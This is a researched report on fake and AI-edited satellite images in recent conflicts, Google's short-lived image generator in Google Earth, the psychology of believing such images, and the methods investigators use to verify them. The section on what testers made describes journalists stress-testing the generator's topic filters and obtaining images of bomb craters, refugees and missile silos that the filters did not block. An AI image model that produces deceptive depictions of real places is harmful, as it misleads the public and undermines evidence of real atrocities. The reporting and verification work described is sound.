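On 11 May 2025, a pro-Pakistan user posted an image of India's Jammu air base with six craters on the runway and nearby buildings. The open-source analyst Aurora Intel showed that someone had added the damage. None of the craters appeared in a Sentinel-2 image taken on 11 May, after the supposed strikes. The investigator Damien Symon also found that the underlying picture was taken before the fighting on 9 and 10 May, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2025).

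An image of Adampur air base in Punjab, viewed over a million times on X, showed two craters. Pro-Pakistan users presented them as proof that Pakistan had destroyed an S-400, India's most advanced air defence system. Symon identified the image as doctored, and a Sentinel-2 image from 11 May showed no craters. NDTV describes the false craters as superimposed black spots, which suggests that someone edited the image by hand. Neither Pham nor NDTV attributes the Jammu or Adampur craters to AI.

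The dispute over the strike continued after the Adampur image was exposed. Pakistan's army said it had destroyed an S-400 battery, but the satellite images at its 12 May briefing showed no visible damage. The next day, Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave a speech at the base with an intact launcher behind him. The army's supporters replied that it had claimed to have destroyed only the radars. Pham found no independently verifiable pictures of any such damage.

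An Indian account posted a very sharp close-up of a bombed hangar at Pakistan's Bholari air base. Pham traced it to a Reddit user, who confirmed using AI to enhance a satellite image. A genuine image from Maxar, now Vantor, showed that India had damaged the hangar's roof, but the AI version had removed a low wall and changed the roof's pattern. The person who made it may have wanted only a clearer picture, but the model could sharpen the image only by adding detail that the satellite never recorded.

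NDTV also lists several pictures that Symon explained without finding any definite edit:

| Place | What the posts said | What Symon found |
|---|---|---|
| Adampur | Pakistan had hit a Sukhoi-30 fighter | A MiG-29 undergoing maintenance in March 2025, near soot from engine tests |
| Bhuj | Pakistan had destroyed an S-400 radar | Probably oil stains in a vehicle yard in February 2025 |
| Naliya | Bombs had darkened the soil by the runway | The shadow of a cloud |
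| Srinagar | Bombs had damaged the airport | No damage; someone had altered or misread the image |

These cases took little or no skill to produce. NDTV presents them all as part of a Pakistani disinformation campaign and says that none of the Indian sites suffered real damage. Symon was more cautious about Adampur. He found only vehicle tracks where Pakistan said it had struck, and called the result of the strike inconclusive.

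### The war in Ukraine

Russia presented faked satellite imagery about the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, before today's AI editors existed. A more recent example is a picture of an airfield at Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv, that a pro-war Russian channel posted on 26 May 2026. It showed huge craters supposedly left by an Oreshnik, a Russian medium-range ballistic missile.

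Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake found no such craters in Sentinel-2 images from 24 and 26 May. These images are too coarse to rule out small damage, but they should show craters as large as those in the picture. Russian propagandists then admitted that the picture was AI-generated, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Russians admit satellite image of "consequences" of Oreshnik strike on Bila Tserkva*. Such admissions are rare, and in most of the other cases the public still does not know who made the picture or with what software.

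### What is missing from the record

All of these cases come from wars or armed attacks. The fact-checks and reports described here document no circulated fake satellite images of refugee camps, military camps, storms, natural floods or wildfires, though such fakes may have circulated without a fact-checker noticing. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of refugees at the Mexican border, but journalists and researchers made these only to test Google Earth's image generator.

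Thompson (2026), in another *Fact Check*, traced an unedited satellite image posted on X in March 2026 to April 1991, when Kuwait's oil wells were burning during the Gulf War. The user had posted it without comment, and other people could easily mistake it for an image of the current war.

The fakes that investigators catch are probably not typical of all fakes. The maker of the Bahrain image left the cars in place, the Gulf image still had the Gemini mark, and the painted-aircraft image had nonsense coordinates. A more careful forger would avoid such mistakes. Popular posts also attract more scrutiny than pictures sent to small private groups. Because the SynthID detector recognises Google's watermark, fact-checkers who rely on it will find more fakes made with Google's tools than with others. The many SynthID results from the Iran war therefore don't show that most forgers used Google AI.

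It is also unclear from the exposed cases how common such fakes are. Africk said that manipulated satellite images had increased, while Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR in July 2026 that they had appeared in limited cases. Neither gave a count. Exposures could rise because there are more fakes or because more people are checking.

Checking every image in a set gives a better estimate of the share of fakes. The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) examined 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published as evidence of damage to US military sites. Reporters first confirmed each location, then compared the images with Sentinel-2 data and, where available, sharper images from Planet. They verified 109, could not reach a conclusion about the other 19, and found no manipulated images.

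Most of the Iranian images in this collection were genuine, which the attention given to the Tehran Times fake could obscure. But the result does not rule out smaller edits. Planet was withholding images taken after 8 March, so the reporters often had only Sentinel-2 images for comparison. In those cases they counted a single damaged structure, even if the Iranian image appeared to show several. They might have missed an edit that added a second wrecked hangar beside one that Iran had really hit.

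## What happened when Google put an image generator inside Google Earth?

Whoever made the fake picture of the Bahrain base needed a view from Google Earth and a separate program to edit it. On 30 July 2026, Google combined the two by adding a "Create image" button to the web version of Google Earth. Within hours, journalists and researchers had used it to add bomb craters, refugees and a nuclear plant to images of real places. Google removed the button the next day.

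### How the tool worked

Horowitz (2026), a product manager for Google Earth, announced the tool in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*. He suggested using it for history lessons, infographics, real estate plans, previews of building projects, and fun. A teacher could ask for a "hyper-realistic" view of Pompeii in 78 AD, the year before Vesuvius buried it. Someone planning a lakeside cabin could see it in a photorealistic picture of the actual plot, but the same realism would also make a false picture convincing.

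To make a picture, a user opened a project, moved the map to a place, clicked the button and typed a request. Nano Banana 2 then returned an altered version of the current view. According to Google's documentation, the tool worked only with overhead imagery, which seems to rule out Street View photographs.

The user could switch between the views before and after the change, then click "Refine image" and type another request. This could help an architect correct a roofline, but it could also let a forger fix a mistake that would reveal the image as fake.

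BOOM reported that the tool was available worldwide from the first day, with no waiting list or vetting. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* says that ordinary users could make only a couple of images a day, while plans costing $75 to $150 a month allowed more. The limit would have frustrated a prankster who needed several attempts, but it would hardly have hindered a government or a well-funded propaganda outlet.

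### The safeguards

Google kept the generated pictures out of the shared map. A user could save one only as an attachment to a placemark, a marked point in a Google Earth project, so other people viewing the same place would still see the ordinary imagery. Google meant this to stop people from mistaking an invented scene for its own imagery. The restriction seems to have worked, since none of the news reports about the tool describes a generated picture appearing in the main map.

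Google's documentation also says that users could not download the pictures or share them directly outside Google Earth. Politis' *BBC*, a short summary of the BBC's reporting, says they could. The disagreement makes little practical difference because anyone could take a screenshot, and Google later complained about shared screenshots.

Reports also conflict over whether the images had a visible watermark, but they almost certainly did. Google's documentation says that every image had both a visible and an invisible watermark. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy*, whose writer tried the tool, also mentions a Gemini mark on every image. Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) says instead that Google used only digital watermarks, so a viewer could not immediately tell that AI had made a picture.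 That concern still holds, since Tech Brew adds that the visible mark was easy to crop out.

An edited image may still mislead people even if the mark stays on it. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary disclaimers often don't stop people from following a chatbot's harmful advice. Her research concerns text, so it is only weak evidence of how people would react to a small logo on a satellite image.

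Google said people who doubted a picture could check it for SynthID, an invisible watermark, by asking the Gemini app or using Google Lens, although testers did not always get the right answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) objects that casual viewers won't do this, and that Google was leaving the checking to the public.

Only Google's blocks on certain topics could stop someone from making a false picture. Google said it prevented "image creation on harmful topics", and in its AI policy it told users not to engage in misinformation or misleading activities. The other safeguards worked only if the picture stayed inside Google Earth, kept its mark, or reached someone who would check it.

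### What the testers made

Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source researcher, published his tests on the day of the launch. He had used the tool to make pictures of refugees near the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a fatal crash on an Amsterdam street, and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. He told NPR that the tool had refused none of his requests. NPR's reporters made a picture of a fire on Iran's Kharg Island, the site of an oil terminal.

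Other newsrooms got similar results. The technology site 404 Media added a homeless encampment and a bomb crater to images of Los Angeles, and protesters outside Google's offices, according to a passage that FlowingData quotes. BOOM reports that BBC Verify made images of a toppled Eiffel Tower, a sinkhole under the Great Pyramid of Giza and Russian tanks in Kyiv. AFP's *Google launches new satellite image AI tool, alarming researchers* (2026) lists images of an explosion in Paris, an Islamic State training ground in Syria and floods across Bangladesh. AFP also made an image of a suspicious warehouse with vans in Georgia, one of the US states that Donald Trump has falsely accused of widespread election fraud.

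A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, added a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart. This example is more worrying than the fallen Eiffel Tower because millions of people could say whether the tower is still standing, but very few know how many silos are in a particular Russian field, and none of them can go there to check.

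Some of the results were unconvincing. When PC Gamer's writer asked for tanks and troops near his home, some of the tanks were as large as buildings. Researchers have found the same problem with scale in other tests of image editors.

The generator did block some topics, but BBC Verify found the blocks inconsistent. It isn't clear how often they worked, because the testers described the images they obtained but did not publish counts of all their attempts. Tech Brew could still generate an image of a nuclear plant in Iran after van Ess had published the same example and Google had replied to him.

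Some of these topics are hard to block without also blocking legitimate uses. A picture of a flooded district might be a hoax or an illustration for a public meeting about sea walls, and the request and the place are the only information the software has. A picture of a bomb crater beside a hospital has far fewer innocent uses, so a filter could reasonably have been stricter about those images.

It is less certain that anyone used the tool to deceive the public during its one day online. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from conflicts, said it had seen people use the tool to create fake military positions and relabel buildings as schools. It did not say whether they were testing the tool or trying to fool someone. Hong writes that users made images "meant for disinformation", but his examples, the Iranian nuclear plant and the refugees at the border, match the pictures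 van Ess made as a warning.

### Google's defence and withdrawal

Google first defended the tool. In its reply to van Ess on X, it said it took misinformation seriously, pointed to SynthID and the topic blocks, and promised to keep updating its protections.

By about 2 p.m. on Friday in New York, Google had announced that it was "rolling back" the tool while it built stronger guardrails, because people had shared screenshots that appeared to violate its policies. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) printed the company's statement in full. In it, Google said that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world" and that geospatial professionals, who work with maps and location data, had found useful purposes for the tool. Google added that the pictures had never appeared in the main Google Earth experience for others to see, and that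 they had watermarks.

The statement did not specify which pictures broke the rules or what the professionals had made, but it amounted to an admission that the topic blocks had let through pictures Google's policies prohibited.

Geoawesome's *Google Shuts Down Nano Banana in Google Earth After Misuse Concerns* makes a fuller case for the tool than Google did. The site, which covers the mapping industry and had welcomed the launch, argues that residents may understand a proposed street more easily from a realistic picture than a technical drawing, and that towns could use such pictures to compare ways of coping with heat. Planners have always drawn things that don't exist yet, and mapping software already combines measurements with predictions and simulations. So GeoConfirmed's view that disinformation was perhaps the tool's only practical use seems too harsh.

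### Did the tool compromise Google Earth as a reference?

Many critics worried more about Google Earth itself than about any one fake. jmason.ie's *How to plant a nuclear plant in Iran* (2026) quotes van Ess's argument. Before a newspaper prints a photograph of a bombed hospital, someone has to compare it with a picture of the same place that everybody accepts as real. If the accepted picture has a date, the comparison can also show when something appeared. Bellingcat exposed Russia's faked MH17 images by showing that the landscape in them did not match Google Earth's images from the claimed dates.

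Van Ess objected that Google would now be making fakes inside the tool people use to check pictures. In *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, anlen and Gregory (2026) make a similar argument on behalf of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video and other visual evidence. They write that Google Earth had become "a generator of plausible realities" as well as a record of reality.

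Jake Godin of Bellingcat, who was more concerned about the consequences, told NPR that fakes would multiply and that governments would be more likely to dismiss genuine satellite images as fake. Ross Burley, who runs the Centre for Information Resilience in London, told AFP that trust built over decades "could be irrevocably damaged overnight".

But the archive did not change. Bellingcat could have repeated its MH17 comparison on 30 July and found the same images with the same dates. Van Ess also exaggerates when he says every frame is dated, because Google Earth gives no date for its 3D views and sometimes only a rough one for its satellite images.

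The tool made Google Earth screenshots less reliable as proof. BOOM points out that investigators who work out where a video was filmed often publish a Google Earth screenshot beside a frame of the video. Readers had some reason to assume that such a screenshot showed what Google's cameras had recorded. Once Google Earth could also produce invented scenes, readers could be sure only by opening the program and finding the place themselves, which most won't do.

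Nobody appears to have measured whether the public's trust in satellite images fell. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* quotes OSINTtechnical, an X account with nearly two million followers, which said the damage to the images' credibility was "immediate" and "catastrophic". That is a strong claim to base on one day's use of a tool that most people never saw.

The Federation of American Scientists warns of a different danger, that a mapping company under government pressure could use an image model to alter the map itself. It could, for example, replace a new missile silo with a believable field. When governments have sensitive sites hidden on maps, the result is usually easy to spot. In 2018, a federation researcher reported that the Russian company Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, which drew attention to them. The federation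 doubts that a realistic replacement would fool a foreign military, but it could mislead researchers who rely on public maps. Google's tool did not alter the map itself, and a company that wanted to do so could use any image editor.

### Would a screenshot and a separate editor have done the same?

People could already make such pictures before the launch, but the button made it easier. The Bahrain fake had appeared five months earlier, and van Ess, one of the critics, agreed that nobody needed the button. In a passage quoted by The Map Room, a blog about maps, he wrote that a forger had needed "a screenshot, a second browser tab and a little patience" on the morning of the launch, but only a sentence by the evening.

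Having the generator inside Google Earth saves a determined forger perhaps a minute or two. A separate editor may even suit the forger better, because it doesn't have to add Google's watermark. Withdrawing the button did little to stop determined forgers, especially as Nano Banana stayed in the Gemini chatbot, where users could still edit images.

The button probably mattered more to people who would never have thought of faking a satellite image. Google put it in a program they already used and invited them to "type whatever you want to see". Godin expected this convenience to lead to many more fakes. According to anlen and Gregory, putting the function in a trusted platform also makes manipulating such images seem normal. Both effects are plausible, since small reductions in effort often bring in many more users, but one day was too short to show whether fakes would have increased.

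Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* gives another reason to object, which doesn't depend on how much time the button saved. It compares the tool to a generator of new words in Oxford University Press's online dictionary. Anyone can invent a word without help, but readers go to a dictionary to find out which words are real, so its publisher has a particular duty not to confuse them. This is a good argument against how Google presented the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool improved the most dangerous fakes.

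Putting the generator inside Google Earth also had a possible advantage. Google knew exactly which view each picture started from, what the user had requested and when, and it could have kept that information with the picture. An image editing tool that receives a screenshot may have only what is visible in it.

### Conditions for a return

Geoawesome wants any new version to keep each picture linked to its request, its source view and its time of creation. It also asks for a prominent frame that clearly distinguishes the picture from ordinary Google Earth imagery, a separate mode for creative work, and stronger controls on requests about conflicts, disasters, elections and critical infrastructure. A frame could be cropped off, but a mark across the whole picture would be harder to remove without spoiling the image.

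WITNESS is more concerned with what companies do before a launch. In their article, anlen and Gregory call for rigorous risk assessments and consultation with affected communities and outside experts. They want companies to show that such products are safe before releasing them worldwide, and to judge them by foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. WITNESS had warned in 2024 that generative AI could produce false evidence of military operations and damaged infrastructure in real places. Testers found problems quickly (van Ess needed only an evening and a few short requests), which supports the case for consultation.

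Geoawesome thinks a better design could make the tool acceptable, but anlen and Gregory question whether guardrails can be enough when the tool's ease of use is part of the problem.

Google has brought back a withdrawn image tool before. It paused Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 after historically inaccurate results and has since rebuilt the safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. Google also described the Google Earth withdrawal as a pause for further work, but it did not explain what the new guardrails would block. When Fortune asked in August whether the tool would return, Google did not immediately answer. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that it has returned.

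## Why does a real location make a false event easier to believe?

Critics of Google's tool assumed that people believe a false event more readily when the place around it is real. They might do so for four reasons. People may think of satellite images as official and expensive. They may look the place up, find the same streets and conclude that the event happened too. Few know what a bombed building looks like from above. And they may extend their trust in a familiar map to any picture that seems to come from it.

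Nobody appears to have tested whether a real location makes a false event easier to believe by showing people the same event in a real place and an invented one. The evidence for each reason in this section comes from related experiments and from false claims that spread online.

### Trust in the source

For decades, almost no one but governments had detailed pictures from space. Reconnaissance satellites first flew in 1960, and their images were highly classified, according to an article on the political science site Good Authority. Civilian programmes later gave researchers and journalists access to some imagery. In 1986, ABC News used pictures from France's SPOT satellite to confirm the Chernobyl meltdown. Private companies began launching satellites in the 1990s.

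McAmis, Sim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 99 people in the United States for *Over Fences and Into Yards* and found that most didn't know commercial satellites existed. The researchers also bought new images of their own campus from one company, with a ground sample distance of 75 centimetres, for about $175 each. The order took a couple of days and required no contact with a human. Two older companies wanted at least $5,000 and $15,000, so the idea that satellite images are expensive is still partly true. The survey was about privacy, however, and people who don't know about commercial satellites don't necessarily trust satellite images.

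*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) provides better evidence. It reports survey experiments on whether commercial satellite images affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies. In one real example it cites, analysts published commercial images of thirteen hidden North Korean missile bases after President Trump said in 2018 that the country was no longer a nuclear threat. In the experiments, such images shifted public opinion, strengthening or weakening the effect of the government's own statements depending on what the images showed.

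People therefore seem willing to accept satellite evidence even against their own government. But Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos studied secrecy rather than forgery. To show that people find satellite images more convincing than ordinary photographs, researchers would have to compare the two as evidence for the same claim.

The images are also less neutral than they may appear. The New Republic notes that the US government supported the commercial industry from the beginning by sharing the cost of new satellites. Buyers can also receive false images. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that someone had altered an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands before he bought it. Trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area, according to Strick (2026) in *OSINT Field Notes #13*.

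### A check that seems to succeed

A person who looks up the site of a fake crater will find the right streets but no crater. The missing crater may not make them suspicious, because a map image taken months ago wouldn't show a real crater from yesterday either.

Matching the streets in an image to the real place is some evidence that the image is genuine. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the image is genuine, a 10% chance that it is an edited view of the real place, and a 40% chance that it shows some other place or an invented one. The matching streets rule out the last possibility. The other two remain in a ratio of 5 to 1, so the viewer should now be about 83% confident that the image is genuine.

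Now suppose edits are more common, and the viewer starts by giving the image a 50% chance of being genuine, a 40% chance of being an edit and a 10% chance of showing a wrong or invented place. The same match should raise the viewer's confidence that the image is genuine only from 50% to 56%. A viewer who has never heard of AI edits gives them no chance, and so ends up certain that the image is genuine. Looking up the streets was a better test when convincing edits were hard to make, and people who learned the habit then may still rely on it too much.

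The psychologist Eryn Newman and her colleagues found that people more often accepted trivia claims when they saw a related photograph, even though the photograph gave no evidence either way. Real streets around a fake crater may have a similar effect, since they match the town but aren't evidence that anyone bombed it. Newman's team did not test maps or satellite images.

Looking up a real place can mislead people, as it did after the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025. Researchers at Yale University found signs of mass killings in satellite images. Social media users then searched Google Maps themselves and falsely claimed to find more bodies and bloodstains, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*. A TikTok video about these maps had nearly 10 million views within a few days.

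The map images dated from March 2024, long before El Fasher fell, and older Google Earth images showed the same discoloured ground before the war. Thai PBS fact-checkers traced one such post to a spot roughly 300 kilometres from the city. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale laboratory that studied the killings, told them that the "bodies" were cattle.

Nobody had edited these images, so anyone who followed the posts to Google Maps would have found the shapes the posts described. It is unknown how many viewers did so or believed the story.

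Other fakes became popular even though the simplest check of their locations would have exposed them. Tehran Times named the wrong country for its picture of the Bahrain base, and the image of painted aircraft had meaningless coordinates. Most people who saw these fakes probably didn't look anything up. A real location may matter more for deceiving journalists and officials, who do check and who can spread a picture to many other people if they believe it.

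### Unfamiliar views from above

A cow and a corpse are easy to tell apart in an ordinary photograph, but in a satellite image both may be a few dark pixels. Abo Marq (2025), in *Satellite Image Does Not Show Recent Blood in Sudan's El Fasher*, examined another widely shared picture, in which an X user had mistaken red patches of ground for puddles of blood. During the fighting between India and Pakistan, people mistook a cloud's shadow and probable oil stains for bomb damage. A forger may not need to draw damage very accurately if so many viewers mistake cattle for corpses and a cloud's shadow for bomb damage.

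Only one small experiment seems to have tested whether people can recognise fake overhead images. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) trained Stable Diffusion in three ways on aerial photographs of American land, each covering a square about 77 metres across. Four people then labelled 836 images as real or fake, with one person judging each image.

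| Images | Number judged | Labelled as real |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 210 | 75% |
| Text2Img | 208 | 57% |
| DreamBooth | 209 | 55% |
| Textual Inversion | 209 | 33% |

The four people recognised about 52% of the fakes, barely better than chance. They also rejected a quarter of the real photographs, so they did not trust every overhead image. But they knew that some of the images were fake, unlike someone scrolling through the news. The image generators are also old now, and they invented whole scenes instead of adding an event to a known place.

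People do almost as badly with pictures taken from the ground. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by over 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. The four participants in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues would have scored about 63% if half of the images had been real. The tests used different fakes, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives little reason to think that the unfamiliar view from above is the main problem.

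An older study more closely resembles AI edits of real places because it used partly altered photographs. In 2017, Nightingale, Wade and Watson reported two experiments with more than 1,300 people, who each judged ten photographs. Some changes were physically implausible, such as shadows from two light sources, and others were plausible, such as added rubbish bins. According to Axios' *We aren't very good at spotting fake photos* (2017), participants were right 60% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second.

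BioMed Central's *Vladimir Putin and the empty chair* (2017) reports that participants who thought a photograph was altered correctly located only 45% of the changes. Someone who suspects that a satellite image has been altered might therefore doubt a genuine building and overlook the fake one beside it.

People may also be too confident in their own judgement. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests one reason is that they remember the fakes they caught but don't notice the ones that fooled them.

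None of these experiments asked people to judge overhead images of craters, floods or burnt buildings. Satellite analysts would presumably find more mistakes in fake damage than other viewers, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### The reputation of the map

Henk van Ess told BBC Verify that a fake made inside Google Earth "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on", as BOOM reports. Someone who has used Google Maps for years to find shops and hotels trusts it because it has usually been right, whatever they believe about satellites.

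The TikTok video about Sudan fits van Ess's explanation, since people who doubted an anonymous account could see the shapes on Google's own map. But the news from El Fasher had also led them to expect bodies, and they might have reacted the same way to a picture from an unknown satellite company.

Viewers also have to recognise the map for its reputation to make an image more believable. A Google Earth view from directly overhead looks much like any other satellite image once someone crops out the logo, buttons and copyright line. The map's reputation should therefore make a full screenshot more believable than a cropped one. It may also make 3D views more believable, because their slightly artificial buildings are easier to recognise.

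### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could edit the same bomb crater into a real view of a little-known town and into an equally realistic view of an invented one. Each participant would see one picture, captioned with the town's name, and estimate the chance that the bombing happened. Asking only whether the picture was fake would miss people who doubt the picture but still believe the story.

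Half of the participants who saw each town could open an online map before answering. If the real town is more convincing mainly because people look it up, its advantage should be larger in this half. If people trust the look of a familiar map, adding the Google Earth frame should make the bombing more believable even to those who can't look anything up.

Other versions of the experiment could test the remaining explanations. The researchers could tell some participants that the picture came from a satellite and others that it came from a hobbyist's drone. They could also put deliberate mistakes in the damage shown and compare satellite analysts with other participants.

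The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose the real town raises belief by 0.2 standard deviations, a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the researchers would need this many people for each town:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

To detect a difference of the same size between the real town's advantage with a map and without one, a study would need about 784 people in each of the four groups, or just over 3,100 in total, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had four.

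### Dismissing genuine images as fake

Because people know that realistic fakes exist, someone who wants to deny a real event can also benefit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* through five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, while the others watched a video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely called the story misinformation. One version of this reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The researchers had written the replies and told participants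 so afterwards.

Among people who had read about the incident, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. An increase of 0.2 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In the first experiment, the share of readers who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

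False denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. In that test, the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections.

It is less clear that the replies changed what people believed. Only one of the four experiments that used silence as the comparison showed a clear drop in belief. In that experiment, which measured whether people thought the politician "really said" the words, the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 35%. A false claim of misinformation also did not do significantly better than a simple denial, so politicians may gain little extra by mentioning fakes. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain from the replies.

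These results may not apply to satellite images of a war. The researchers studied embarrassing remarks, which are very different from a massacre, and tested no still images. They also finished before realistic image generators became widely available, and those generators may have made false denials more believable.

Satellite images may be easier to deny than video. Viewers can recognise a politician in a video themselves, but they usually need an analyst to tell them that a cluster of shapes in a satellite image is probably a group of bodies. In this respect, satellite images are more like written reports, against which false denials worked best.

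El Fasher seems a likely place to find a real example. The Yale laboratory identified at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains in and around the city between 26 October and 28 November, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025). More than 80 clusters lay outside the city, which the laboratory took as evidence that the RSF had killed people trying to flee.

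The RSF's leader announced an investigation into violations by his soldiers, but the group still denied killing people for ethnic reasons (The Star, 2025). In August, before El Fasher fell, the RSF had dismissed rights groups' reports of killings nearby as fabricated, according to Sudans Post's *RSF denies El Fasher massacre amid war crime claims* (2025). But there seems to be no public record of the RSF calling the satellite images fake.

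A clearer case involves a photograph that, as far as is known, was not taken by a satellite. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities said that around 170 people had died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that investigators then confirmed the photograph was authentic. The accounts that dismissed it did not belong to the military that carried out the strikes, so the dividend can benefit someone who hasn't lied.

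Alimardani and Rigot also describe how the usual signs of AI can discredit real people. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English on his blanket was garbled. But mass-produced textiles often have misspelled text on them. People can mistake genuine satellite images for fakes in the same way, since ordinary processing leaves oddities in them too.

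A government could also publish a forged satellite image to dispute a genuine one. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a military that destroys a school and then publishes a fake image showing it still standing. Both images would match a map of the real location, so a reader couldn't tell which was fake by checking the streets.

### How a real location helps debunkers

A real location also gives fact-checkers something to compare with a fake, like the old Google Earth view that helped expose the Bahrain picture. When an invented scene has no named location, as with the painted aircraft, they have no such view to compare it with. Vantor's Stephen Wood told SpaceNews that fakes are easy to point out because so many commercial images are now available.

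A real location lends credibility even when the map itself is false. In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that copied squares of forest on Yandex Maps hid a Russian military facility near St Petersburg. Images from other providers showed the buildings and paved ground underneath. Strick says the repeated trees made this edit easy to notice, and a less repetitive AI edit could have been harder to spot from the image alone.

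A fake image of a real place is more likely to fool someone who only glances at it, but it is also easier to expose by comparing it carefully with genuine images of that place. People usually see the fake before anyone makes that comparison. The TikTok video about Sudan reached millions of people within days, and satellite companies sometimes withhold the images needed for a comparison.

The comparison can also mislead when the place really was attacked, as the Bahrain base was. Strick notes that the real damage there did not make the fabricated picture authentic. Fact-checkers have to establish whether the buildings in the picture were hit, not just whether there was an attack.

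## How do investigators check a suspect overhead image?

In an invented example, an anonymous account posts an overhead image of a real hospital with a bomb crater about 30 metres wide beside it. According to the caption, an air strike hit the grounds late in the morning of 14 June, and the image came from a well-known satellite company. Each pixel spans 0.3 metres of ground, so the crater covers about 100 by 100 pixels. An open-source investigator has to find out separately whether someone altered the image and whether a bomb fell, because answering one question doesn't settle the other.

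### From the first post to the base image

Investigators look for the earliest copy of the picture, usually with a reverse image search, which finds other places it appears online. An early copy may have a different caption, or an AI tool's mark along an edge that later users cropped off. DW found several recent reposts of the false picture of burning oil fields in the Gulf this way, but did not identify who made it.

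The satellite company named in the caption may be able to settle the matter quickly. These companies catalogue each image by number and capture time, and the investigator can search the catalogue or ask the press office. A logo on the picture doesn't prove that it came from the company, since the impostors who used MizarVision's name on X also copied its logo.

Satellite orbits are also public, and free software can calculate where a satellite was at a given minute. If none of the company's satellites could have photographed the hospital on the morning of 14 June, the credit is false. If one could have, that shows only that the picture is possible, because the satellite may have been pointed elsewhere.

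The investigator next geolocates the picture by matching the hospital's outline, the road junction and the rows of trees to reference imagery. According to BOOM, such comparisons also appear in human rights reports and court submissions. Geolocation exposes a picture with the wrong place name, but the hospital picture passes this check because everything around the crater is real.

The investigator then searches dated archives, such as the historical images in Google Earth, for the base image. Two satellite passes almost never produce the same view, because the camera angle changes slightly, making walls lean differently, and cars and clouds move. If an image from the previous October has the same ambulances at the entrance and the same lorry halfway round the roundabout, someone made the posted picture from it. Cars in unchanged positions revealed that the Bahrain image was fake.

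A lorry on a roundabout is better evidence than a wreck in a yard, because the lorry is there for seconds while the wreck may not move for months. If AI regenerates the whole image, it may redraw the vehicles slightly, so the investigator should compare their positions and not expect identical pixels.

Investigators can prove that a posted picture is an edit by finding the base image. If they can't find one, the picture may still be fake, because the forger may have bought a recent image that no public map includes. The archive also helps only if someone looks closely. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image, "most likely nobody will notice."

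### Measuring the shadows

Shadows can show that a base image comes from the wrong season or time of day. On level ground, the length of an upright object's shadow is

length = height ÷ tan(sun elevation)

where the sun elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. Online calculators give it for any place, date and time.

Suppose the hospital is 15 metres tall and the sun was 60 degrees above the horizon at the claimed time. Its shadow should be 15 ÷ tan 60° = 8.7 metres long, or 29 pixels. In the posted picture, the shadow measures 71 pixels, or 21.3 metres. Dividing 15 by 21.3 gives 0.70, the tangent of about 35 degrees, so the sun was at about that angle. That is much too low for late morning in mid-June, but it fits a base image from October.

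Investigators can also check the direction of a shadow, which points directly away from the sun. If the sun was in the south-southeast, the shadow should run north-northwest. Investigators need to know which way is north in the picture, which geolocation will already have shown.

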